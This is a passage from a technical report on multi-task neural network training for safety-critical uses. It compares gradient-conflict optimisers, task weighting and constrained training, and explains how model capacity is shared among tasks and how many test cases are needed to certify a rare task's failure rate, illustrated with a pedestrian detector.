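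In the one-parameter example, neither algorithm changes θ once it lies between 0 and 1. The two gradients are then single numbers with opposite signs, and removing the conflicting part of each leaves zero. MGDA weights the lane gradient by 1 − θ and the pedestrian gradient by θ, and this combination is also zero. Both methods therefore stay where training starts, with a pedestrian loss of 0.81 if θ starts at 0.1 and 0.01 if it starts at 0.9. Every such point is Pareto optimal and neither algorithm has a criterion for choosing among them, so the starting point determines the trade-off.

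Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They argue that the second outcome is unlikely in practice, because training estimates gradients from small random batches and the noise will rarely leave them exactly opposed. That argument is reasonable for a network with millions of parameters, but the noise is unrelated to which task matters more.

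Even when task gradients conflict, averaging them is still the right way to lower the average loss. "Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" hypothesizes that conflict does damage when it is combined with two other conditions, that one gradient is much larger than the other and that the loss curves steeply. A step would then help the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and harm the other task more.

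### Whether the special optimisers help

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including more than 30 percentage points on a set of reinforcement-learning robot tasks. Two 2022 studies questioned such results.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several special optimisers with the plain sum of the losses. They used the plain sum with the usual protections against overfitting, which is learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. No special optimiser consistently did better than the plain sum on images or simulated robot tasks. On 40 facial attributes, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On 50 robot tasks, training took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

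One proposed partial explanation is that special optimisers reduce overfitting. MGDA can stop wherever some weighted combination of the task gradients is zero, including many points where training on the plain sum of the losses would continue. Stopping early is a well-known way to avoid overfitting, and a developer can do it without a special optimiser. However, the comparison on facial attributes used average accuracy over the 40 tasks and only three training runs per method, so it could have missed a substantial change in accuracy on one attribute.

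Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results traced a trade-off front between the two languages, and PCGrad, MGDA and the other specialised optimisers only reached points along it. Which optimiser ranked highest depended on the weight given to each language in the score. PCGrad beat MGDA when the languages counted equally, but MGDA did better when French counted for 90%.

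They also found that trying only three learning rates, as researchers often do, made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random starting point did. A small reported gain can therefore come from a learning rate that happened to suit one method better, even if the researchers repeated every run several times.

*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) tested fixed weights on larger collections of images and measured how often gradients conflicted. Models with very frequent conflict usually performed poorly, for instance early in training. At lower levels, the amount of conflict correlated poorly with performance. Conflict often became more common towards the end of training, while the loss was still falling. The learning rate clearly affected the amount of conflict, but model size had little effect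 on it, although model size did affect how well joint training worked.

The one-parameter example suggests why conflict can increase as a model improves. At θ = 3 both losses are high and both gradients point the same way. The gradients start to conflict only when θ passes 1 and reaches the front. So conflict can mean that training has already made the improvements that help every task, and a developer can't infer the harm to a particular task from the number of conflicts.

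*The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) cites a "negative ratio" of 53.8% as confirmation of an intrinsic conflict between writing a radiology report and satisfying clinical constraints. If the ratio is the share of steps with opposed gradients, two unrelated gradients would already give about 50%. Testing whether the model satisfies the clinical constraints on new scans would give better evidence of harm.

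Royer and colleagues also searched automatically for weights that raise average accuracy. They used images of six kinds, all with the same set of object labels. In this report's terms the kinds are subgroups of one task, but weights affect them in the same way. For a small network, accuracy changed as follows:

| Kind of image | Equal weights | Weights found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 55.64% | 60.43% |
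| Quick drawings | 60.69% | 63.58% |
| Clip art | 56.31% | 58.31% |
| Paintings | 40.95% | 41.32% |
| Infographics | 20.46% | 19.45% |
| Sketches | 46.64% | 45.00% |
| Average | 46.78% | 48.01% |

The search raised the average, as designed, but two of the six kinds got worse, including infographics, which were already by far the weakest. If a developer tunes task weights this way, whether the model favors lanes or pedestrians depends on which gives the better average.

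### Outcomes that fixed weights miss

The losses of a deep network are not convex, so some of the Pareto front may be unreachable with any fixed weights. Suppose a developer can produce only three models, with these lane and pedestrian losses: A has 0 and 1, B has 0.6 and 0.6, and C has 1 and 0. All three are Pareto optimal. With a lane weight of w and a pedestrian weight of 1 − w, the weighted sums are 1 − w for A, 0.6 for B and w for C. Either A or C always scores 0.5 or less, so no weights select B, even though it is the only model that would meet a limit of 0.7 on each loss.

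Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that this can happen in linear networks whose shared layer is narrower than the number of tasks, so the tasks compete for it. The achievable outcomes then form several curved surfaces, and fixed weights can miss Pareto optimal points where the surfaces meet, which tend to be the balanced outcomes. Fixed weights reach the whole Pareto front only if the tasks satisfy a restrictive condition. In a simple random model, the probability of satisfying it shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

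Another test used data from a robot arm, with three tasks and a shared layer of width one. Training with 100,000 random sets of task weights mostly produced models that did well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest, whereas MGDA found a balanced model.

This doesn't contradict Xin and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues call those findings valuable, but point out that the theory behind them assumes convex losses, so it can't explain why fixed weights work well in modern networks. Hu and colleagues' own proof covers only shared layers with a single unit or with one unit fewer than the number of tasks. A linear network at least as wide as the number of tasks can fit every task as well as a linear model can, so there is no trade-off between tasks.

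One proposed remedy is to choose at random between two networks, A and C, for each input. Using each half the time gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both tasks, which is lower than B's. This works in theory and could satisfy a limit on task risk, but the car has to carry two networks, and half the time it uses the one that is bad at detecting pedestrians.

### The dispute since 2025

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, retested 16 methods, including equal weights. They found that whether specialised optimisers beat equal weights depends on how demanding the combination of tasks is. On street scenes, specialised optimisers had no clear advantage with two tasks. An advantage appeared when Gama and Grassi added a third task, separating individual objects, and grew when they increased the number of object classes from 7 to 19. On the hardest version, most of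 the specialised optimisers they had kept after a first round of tests beat equal weights by a clear margin. PCGrad and MGDA were not among those kept.

Equal weights are a weaker baseline than tuned ones, though, and Gama and Grassi also conclude that fixed weights can be competitive. Good fixed weights are hard to find because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of tasks. In one of their tests, a single small network had to reconstruct two overlapping handwritten digits, and every method did about 20% worse than separate networks.

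Researchers still disagree about how much conflicting gradients matter. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning*, regard them as the main reason that shared models can perform worse than single-task ones, and propose a method to remove every conflict. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in large-scale language-model training, where task gradients mostly agree or are nearly unrelated. It therefore adjusts the mix of training data instead.

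A special optimiser may find a better trade-off when there are many different tasks, and may save the developer from searching for task weights. But the studies mostly rank methods by averages, so they offer a safety case little evidence that any particular optimiser will protect the pedestrian task.

### Uneven progress in language models

A task can fall behind even when its gradient doesn't conflict with the others. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, sampling every task equally often. In a mixture of three kinds of mathematics problem, the squared gradients for basic arithmetic were up to 33 times as large as those for the other tasks, which they describe as in effect training arithmetic at about 5.7 times the learning rate. Yet arithmetic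 improved the least in the second half of training.

Wu and colleagues then sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, to test whether these tasks had the most to gain. In the largest model, arithmetic accuracy rose from 99.2% to 99.6%, while accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 41.4% to 34.2%. They could not explain the gradient imbalance by prompt length, rewards or other training statistics. Equal task weights therefore do not give tasks equal influence over the shared parameters.

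GRPO, the training method in these experiments, has another source of imbalance. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, none is above average and the prompt contributes no gradient. A task on which the model almost always fails can therefore receive very little training, whatever its official weight.

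*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. The method raises the weights of tasks that score badly or improve slowly, and keeps sampling until each task has its intended share of prompts with a usable gradient. On nine puzzle tasks, it raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 percentage points over ordinary GRPO and by 6 points over a stronger baseline. The setting that most improved accuracy on the worst task also lowered the average. A gentler setting improved accuracy on the hard tasks but did worse on the easy ones than the stronger baseline.

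In one three-task experiment, training strictly for the worst task put nearly all the weight on whichever task was currently last, and one task received almost no training after the early steps. *Chem-R* (2025) takes a simpler approach for a chemistry model. It measures accuracy on each task before the final stage of training, then samples the weaker tasks more often.

Ramesh and colleagues' method formally aims to maximise average reward while keeping the difference between any two tasks below a chosen amount. This is useful for a general-purpose assistant, but a safety limit applies to each task separately. A model that fails half the time on every task has no gap, while a model that reads 90% of signs and finds 99.95% of pedestrians has a wide gap and may meet both its requirements.

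### Task weights and explicit limits

If a developer sets no task weights, the mix of training cases and the units of each loss determine them. With a plain average over all cases, the invented driving network would give lanes 90% of the weight and pedestrians 1%, because those are their shares of the recorded cases. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres makes a squared-error loss and its gradient 10,000 times as large. In Kurin and colleagues' street-scene experiment, the loss for estimating distance was about a tenth of the loss for labelling objects.

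These choices can determine which task ends up with the errors, so they are safety decisions, even if an engineer makes them to speed up training. A safety case should record them, the sampling rates, the results for each task, and who accepted the resulting trade-off. A change in the data mix deserves the same scrutiny as a change in the weights, because it can have the same effect.

Training under explicit limits starts from the requirement instead. In the one-parameter example, the developer could ask for the lowest possible lane loss with a pedestrian loss of at most 0.1. The usual method adds a multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable task weight:

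minimise θ² + λ((θ − 1)² − 0.1)

Training alternates between lowering this total and adjusting λ. λ rises when the pedestrian loss is above 0.1 and falls when it is below, but never drops under zero. The process settles at θ = 0.68, where the pedestrian loss is 0.1 and the lane loss is 0.47. A weighted sum with a pedestrian weight of 0.68 would give the same result, but the developer would have to find that weight by trial and error.

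The two approaches also behave differently when the requirements are impossible to meet. If both losses must be at most 0.1, training on a weighted sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 still converges smoothly to θ = 0.1, and the total loss is low. With a limit on each task, both multipliers keep growing because no value of θ satisfies both limits. This growth is a sign that the developer should relax a requirement, use a larger backbone or give one task its own network. The sign is less clear in a deep network, where the multipliers also grow if training fails to find an acceptable solution that exists.

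Training with limits can still miss the models that fixed weights miss. For given multipliers, the total is still a weighted sum, so with the three models above, training could switch between A and C and never settle on B. Adding a penalty on the square of any excess over a limit can avoid this. With limits of 0.7, A and C each exceed one limit by 0.3 and B exceeds neither, so a large enough penalty gives B the lowest total of the three.

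As with the worst-task objective, a good training result does not certify the model, because the limit applies to the training loss and not to the task risk. A developer would therefore set the limit well below the value that seems sufficient, then count the misses on images not used for training or for choosing weights.

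## How a model's capacity is divided among its tasks

In the one-parameter example, no choice of weights could bring both losses down to 0.1. With a second shared parameter, each task could have had its own, and both losses could have reached zero. A model's capacity is this limited room, which its tasks may compete for. If the driving network misses pedestrians because it lacks capacity, a bigger backbone should help.

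Researchers measure capacity in different ways, and the measures don't all support the same conclusion about bigger models. Some researchers count the units in the shared layer. Others estimate how much of a layer is used for a single input feature, or how many parameters effectively serve only one task.

### The width of the shared layer

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, measure capacity by the width r of the shared layer, which is how many numbers it passes to the heads. Their simplest model is linear and has k tasks. For an input x, its prediction on task i is

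x B Aᵢ

The matrix B is the backbone, and the head Aᵢ takes a weighted sum of the r numbers that B outputs. A single linear task needs a width of only 1, because its prediction is one weighted sum of the inputs.

If r is at least k, no task interferes with another, because B can hold each task's best single-task solution in its own column. But the tasks also gain nothing from being trained together, since each gets the same solution that training on it alone would produce, including any overfitting to a small data set. Wu and colleagues therefore advise making the shared layer narrower than all the single-task layers combined.

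In a narrower layer, the tasks compete for columns, as in Hu and colleagues' linear networks. Wu and colleagues prove that, for tasks with the same inputs, the best shared layer of width r keeps the r directions that account for most of the weighted labels. Suppose the three driving tasks have unrelated labels of equal size, the task weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the shared layer has width 2. The best layer uses one column for lanes, one for signs and none for pedestrians. The pedestrian head can do no better than output zero for every image, even though the weighted loss is at its minimum for this network.

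Real networks need more than one unit per task. Wu and colleagues trained a recurrent text network on six sentence-classification tasks, trying shared widths from 5 to 500, and got the best overall accuracy at 100. When each task had its own network, the best widths added up to 1,205.

| Task | Best width alone | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in the shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Stanford treebank) | 200 | 82.3% | 90.8% |
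| Film reviews (second collection) | 200 | 76.4% | 96.0% |
| Customer reviews | 5 | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 200 | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Positive or negative opinion | 500 | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| Type of question | 100 | 85.7% | 78.7% |

Four tasks improved and two got worse. The largest gains were on the two collections of film reviews, which may overlap. On question type, the error rate rose from 14.3% to 21.3%, an increase of about half. That task had done best with 100 units when it was alone, but here it shared 100 units with five other tasks. Wu and colleagues chose the width that gave the best overall accuracy, so a developer who cared mainly about question type might have chosen a different one.

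### The share of a layer that one feature gets

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if it lets them overlap. A feature is some property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define capacity as the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives. Each feature i has a vector Wᵢ, which records how strongly it affects each dimension of the layer, and its capacity is

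Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The numerator depends on the length of the feature's own vector. The denominator is the numerator plus the feature's overlaps with the other features. If two features share a single dimension and their vectors are 2 and 1, the stronger feature has a capacity of 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and the weaker one 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and their sum can't exceed the number of dimensions.

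Training that minimises the total loss gives capacity to whichever feature lowers the loss most per unit of added capacity. At the best allocation, all partly represented features have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit would stay above this level even then, and gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below this level even with no capacity yet. Leaving out a feature of the second kind minimises the total loss, so more training steps would not bring it back.

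Scherlis and colleagues work this out exactly for a toy network that has to add up the squares of its input features, each multiplied by an importance. Take six features and three dimensions, with five features of importance 1 and one less important feature. Their formulas give the importance below which the network drops the sixth feature:

| How often each feature is active | Importance below which the network drops the sixth feature |
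|---|---|
| 60% of inputs | 1.00 |
| 10% of inputs | 0.18 |
| 1% of inputs | 0.018 |

When features are active most of the time, the network drops the sixth feature as soon as it matters slightly less than the others. Features that are seldom active rarely interfere with each other, so the network can overlap them and keep more of them.

In a driving network, a feature's importance to the loss would depend on how often it matters, how much error it prevents, and the weight of the tasks that use it. The harm from missing a person counts towards that importance only if the developer includes it in the loss or the data mix. A feature that only pedestrian detection uses, such as the outline of someone half hidden by a parked car, could fall below the threshold. Features that the lane and sign tasks also need, such as edges, would probably stay above it. The network can confuse a partly represented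 feature with an overlapping one when both are present, so a detector might work well on most streets and fail in one particular kind of scene. All this is an analogy from a network with a handful of artificial features, and Scherlis and colleagues did not test it on images.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that large language models drop features outright. Its toy network compresses many features into a narrow layer and has to recover them. In one regime, the network represents the most frequent features perfectly and drops the rest. Dropping a feature that appears in one input in a thousand adds about 0.0013 to the loss, compared with about 1.33 for dropping everything. In the other regime, called strong superposition, the network represents all the features with some overlap, and the loss is inversely proportional to the layer's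 width.

Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, largely determined which regime the toy network ended up in. With the same data and width, the network kept rare features at one value of weight decay and dropped them at another. Engineers normally choose this value to prevent overfitting, without any particular task in mind.

Liu and colleagues report that four families of openly available language models match the strong-superposition regime. Such models probably have some representation of most features, including rare ones. But in the toy network, frequent features tended to have longer vectors, and the weakly represented ones overlapped more. A rare feature may therefore be present but noisy. Having a vector for a word or concept also doesn't show that the model performs a task well.

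### The effective share of the parameters

Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, infer each task's capacity from the model's results on that task, without looking inside the network. They trained more than 200 translation models, with 20 million to one billion parameters, mostly on two language pairs at a time. A fraction p of the training examples came from one pair and the rest from the other. Each pair had at least 600 million sentences and training ran almost to convergence, so model size was the main limit on performance.

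The loss of each language pair on new sentences followed a scaling law:

L = βN^(−α) + L∞

N is the number of parameters. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even in an infinitely large model, and the other term is the reducible loss. Changing p changed β but had little effect on α or L∞. Fernandes and colleagues could therefore calculate the size of a model trained on one pair alone that would reach the same loss. This effective number of parameters is fN, with

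f = (β₁/βₚ)^(1/α)

where β₁ is the value of β when the model trains on that pair alone. The effective share f did not depend on the size of the model.

For translation out of English, a language pair's effective share of the model (f) was roughly equal to its weight in training (p), so a pair with half the examples did about as well as it did in a separate model half the size. Pairs with small weights had effective shares larger than their weights. German, with 5% of the examples, had an effective share of more than 15%. In models that translated into English, a pair with a 5% weight had an effective share of more than 30%. No block of parameters is reserved for German, and the shares of two languages can add up to more than one because both can use the same parameters. Surprisingly, German did no better with French as its partner than with Chinese.

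If the reducible loss is proportional to (fN)^(−α), a task with share f of the model has f^(−α) times the reducible loss it would have with the whole model. For example, if α = 0.3, a task with a tenth of the model has 10^0.3, or about two, times the reducible loss.

| Effective share | Reducible loss, relative to having the whole model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.23 |
| 30% | 1.44 |
| 15% | 1.77 |
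| 10% | 2.00 |
| 5% | 2.46 |
| 1% | 3.98 |

Compared with a single-task baseline of the same size, every share below 100% means negative transfer. But the German model with a 15% share does better than a separate model with 5% of the parameters. Standley and colleagues found the same reversal when they changed the size of their baselines.

Doubling the model's size would lower every task's reducible loss by about 19%. The task with a tenth of the model would still have twice the reducible loss it would have with the whole model, because its share f stays the same. If those two losses were 0.20 and 0.10, making the model ten times larger would halve them to 0.10 and 0.05, shrinking the gap from 0.10 to 0.05. A large enough model might therefore meet a safety limit even though sharing still raises the task's loss.

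That prediction is less certain for a rare task, because Fernandes and colleagues tested no weight between zero and 5%, and all their language pairs had abundant data. The law also describes average loss. An automatic score of translation quality followed that loss almost linearly, but the rate at which a detector misses people might not.

### Adding languages to larger models

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied a less favourable case, with many more languages and often little text in some of them. They ran 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For a model that learns K languages from equal amounts of text, they fitted the loss on each language as

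L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

D is the amount of text per language. The exponent φ, which describes competition for capacity, was 0.11. The exponent ψ, which describes whether languages help one another to learn from less text, was −0.04, and the negative sign means that they do. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the capacity term by about 16% and lowers the data term by about 5%.

Under this law, quadrupling the number of languages without making the model worse at any of them would take 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is about a third less text per language. If the model stays the same size while the number of languages quadruples, each language's effective share is 1/1.4, or 71%, meaning that its capacity term is that of a model 71% as large. An equal division of the parameters would leave each language with only 25%, so on average languages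 compete for capacity much less than they would if each had its own separate parameters.

The added loss from extra languages was smaller in larger models, but it did not disappear. Longpre and colleagues also found that increasing model size reduced this loss more than adding text did.

Individual languages differ widely from the averages. Longpre and colleagues estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others in models with 2 billion parameters. The score is negative if training on two languages in equal parts requires more text in the target language than training on that language alone. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, but Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with every other language in the comparison. How much one language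 helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from related training results, so individual scores are less certain than the overall pattern.

Experiments on images likewise suggest that size helps. Royer and colleagues compared jointly trained networks with single-task networks of the same size and found that the joint networks usually compared more favorably as size increased. For photographs paired with sketches, joint training went from harmful to helpful. Even when the joint networks did better on new images, they mostly did not fit their training data better. Their advantage therefore seems to come from less overfitting, which does not help a task that is failing for lack of capacity.

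### Whether large models have room to spare

Extra capacity goes to a rare task, such as detecting pedestrians, only if using it there lowers the training loss more than using it elsewhere. A model can usually still learn more from common data, so even one with billions of parameters may not use its extra capacity for the rare task. The results above do, however, partly support the view that competition for capacity is a problem of small networks.

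Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this on language models. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and checked whether the models could complete sentences about these people. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training text, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many people to learn had near-zero accuracy when the biographies made up as much as 30% of the text, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

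More training barely helped below the threshold. With a share of 20%, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The loss on the biographies showed a similar jump, so the threshold does not simply come from counting only exact answers as correct.

The explanation resembles the one for dropped features. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, where the best use of limited space is whatever adds most value. In a simplified version of their argument, suppose that the web loss is proportional to M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, and that each unit of capacity spent on biographies lowers their loss by a fixed amount. If r is the biographies' share of the training text, learning them becomes worthwhile when

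r/(1 − r) > constant × M^(−(α+1))

With α = 0.3, ten times the capacity lowers this threshold by a factor of about 20. That is a strong argument for larger models if the rare material stays the same. But the threshold never reaches zero, and a developer who uses the extra capacity to add tasks or more varied data may raise it again. Crossing the threshold also means only that the model starts to learn the material, which is a much weaker result than missing at most one person in a thousand.

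Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They also found them when the rare material was a skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, mixed into a collection of mathematical texts. This skill is closer to a task in a multi-task model than a list of birthplaces is. However, shares of 20% or 30% are not rare in the ordinary sense. The thresholds were so high because the biographies contain a lot of unrelated information for such small models to learn. A simpler task might need a much smaller share, so these results do not show that a pedestrian task with 1% of the cases would fail.

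These results also make small trial models less reliable. Royer and colleagues found that the ranking of task weights often stayed the same across sizes of the same kind of network, so a developer could search for good weights on a small version. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model can show no benefit from data that a larger one learns well. The two findings are compatible if the search concerns common tasks, but near a threshold, a trial on a small model could mislead the developer about the task that matters most.

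One remedy is to raise the task's share of the training data. Gu and colleagues had success with two others: training on a random subset of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, and rewriting the biographies more compactly. Compact rewriting seems better for a safety-critical task, because discarding data deliberately leaves out some cases.

The evidence that networks drop some features entirely comes from toy networks. The sudden thresholds come from real language models, though mostly with artificial data. The multilingual results come from models of up to 8 billion parameters, a size that is in use but much smaller than the leading commercial models. The evidence for strong superposition comes from released language models, but it concerns representations, not performance on tasks. None of these studies measured how capacity is divided in a deployed driving network, where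 the car's computer limits the size of the backbone.

A rare task can also be hard to check. In Millinghoffer and colleagues' data on compounds and proteins, about 90% of the possible results were missing, and some of the 244 tasks may have had little more than 100 known results. They divided the data into ten parts, so each part would contain about ten results for such a task. They conclude that the risk on tasks with so little data cannot be estimated reliably, whatever share of the network those tasks receive.

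## What tests and proofs can establish about one task

The number of cases a test needs depends on the limit on the failure rate that the developer wants to certify. If the network's parameters are fixed, the test cases are independent random draws from one task's operating distribution, and someone can tell whether the network failed on each case, then the number follows from the binomial distribution, whatever the network's internal structure. A pedestrian head on a shared backbone therefore needs as many test cases as a separate pedestrian network.

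### Counting failures

If the true miss rate is p, the probability of at most k misses in n cases is

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases are misses. The exact upper limit on the miss rate, usually called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which this probability equals δ, the accepted chance of error. If the miss rate were any higher, the probability of so few misses would be below δ, so the limit has confidence 1 − δ.

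With no misses, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Requiring it to be at most δ gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of one in a thousand and 95% confidence, n is 2,995. Each miss raises the number of cases needed:

| Misses in the test | Cases needed for a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | about 10,510 |
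| 10 | about 16,960 |

The "even" network from the first example, which missed 10 of 10,000 pedestrians, therefore does not get its certificate. Its observed miss rate is exactly 0.1%, but the upper limit is about 0.17%. Also, only pedestrian cases count. If they make up 1% of the cases recorded on a test drive, the developer needs to record about 300,000 cases to get 2,995 of them, unless pedestrian images are sampled separately.

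A good network can easily fail the shortest test, which allows no misses in 2,995 cases. A network that misses 0.05% of pedestrians, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer needs a test of about 19,400 cases that allows up to 12 misses.

The developer must choose the size of the test beforehand. Suppose someone plans 2,995 cases, sees one miss, and extends the test to 4,742 in the hope of no more. A network exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Retraining after a miss and testing again on the same images is worse, because the images have now influenced the network. (Testing several tasks at once needs a further correction.)

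The confidence describes the test, not the particular network. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that classical 95% confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough. Calculating that probability requires a starting belief about the failure rate, which the classical method does not use.

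### What the count takes for granted

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) lists two assumptions behind such a calculation. The test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in operation, and the oracle, which decides whether an output was right, must never make a mistake.

The oracle for a pedestrian detector is usually a person who labels images, and people also overlook pedestrians half hidden behind a van. If the labellers overlook half of the pedestrians that the network misses, the test counts only half of the network's misses. A test of 2,995 cases with no recorded misses then supports an upper limit of about 0.2% on the miss rate, rather than 0.1%.

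Test cases can just as easily fail to be independent. A camera that records ten frames of each person produces 2,995 frames from about 300 people. If the network tends to get all ten frames right or all ten wrong, the test counts as only about 300 independent cases, and the limit it supports is 1%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which even small departures from independence significantly affected the reliability an assessor could claim.

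### Very rare failures

When p is small, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p test cases with no failures. A limit ten times stricter therefore needs ten times as many cases. Testing is manageable for a limit of one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 cases, but infeasible for the limits required in aviation.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, it is 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

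They then considered two ways around the problem. The first was to extrapolate from a program's improvement during debugging. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to about 0.0008 with six removed. A system with ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, reaching that level would mean removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend holds far beyond any data.

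The second was to run tests faster than real time. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. A flight-control system gets at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. A network that reads medical scans is closer to the first system, but someone has to determine the right answer for every scan, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

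Running several versions of a program and letting them vote doesn't make very low failure rates measurable either. The system then fails when two versions fail together, which happens too rarely to measure. In one example, 100 years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure even if joint failures were a thousand times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice. Each kind had limits as the requirement became stricter, and even combined they fell short of it, often by several orders of magnitude. Readers have since taken the paper to set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*,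 reject that reading because what a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They call it absurd to claim the same limit for everything.

They also concede that cheap computing has made very long tests practical, because engineers can now simulate them. The question is then whether the simulator and the oracle are right, rather than whether there are enough test cases. This concern applies quite strongly to driving networks, because a developer can learn little from a billion simulated pedestrians about real ones that the simulator models badly.

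Zhao and colleagues give one fatality per 10 billion miles as an example target for self-driving cars. Under the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles without a fatality to show that it meets this target. At two million miles a week, the pace of Waymo's fleet in the autumn of 2025, that would take about 287 years, and the software could not change during that time.

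One option is to lower the reliability required of the component. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain has a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one, either of which can shut the reactor down. The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for the hardware system, and later tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence. The same approach could make a pedestrian head certifiable if a radar that doesn't depend on the network also triggers braking for people. The safety case then has to show that the two don't fail together.

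### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor treats the unknown failure rate as a random quantity. They start with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible rate before the test, and update it with the results. Strong earlier evidence can then replace some of the test cases. But nobody has a well-founded probability for every possible failure rate, and when the test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape. Zhao and colleagues warn that a mathematically convenient prior can introduce unjustified assumptions.

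Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.01%". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test, so that conclusion holds for all the others.

In Bishop and colleagues' version, the assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. Before any testing, the worst prior puts a probability of 1 − x on exactly y and the rest on certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

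x + y − xy

With 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most y = 0.0005, the bound is 0.0105. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% of doubt, which the worst prior places on certain failure. A single success rules out certain failure, so the worst prior changes as results come in. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound is 0.000573. Further successes cannot bring it below 0.0005, because the worst prior puts no probability on smaller values.

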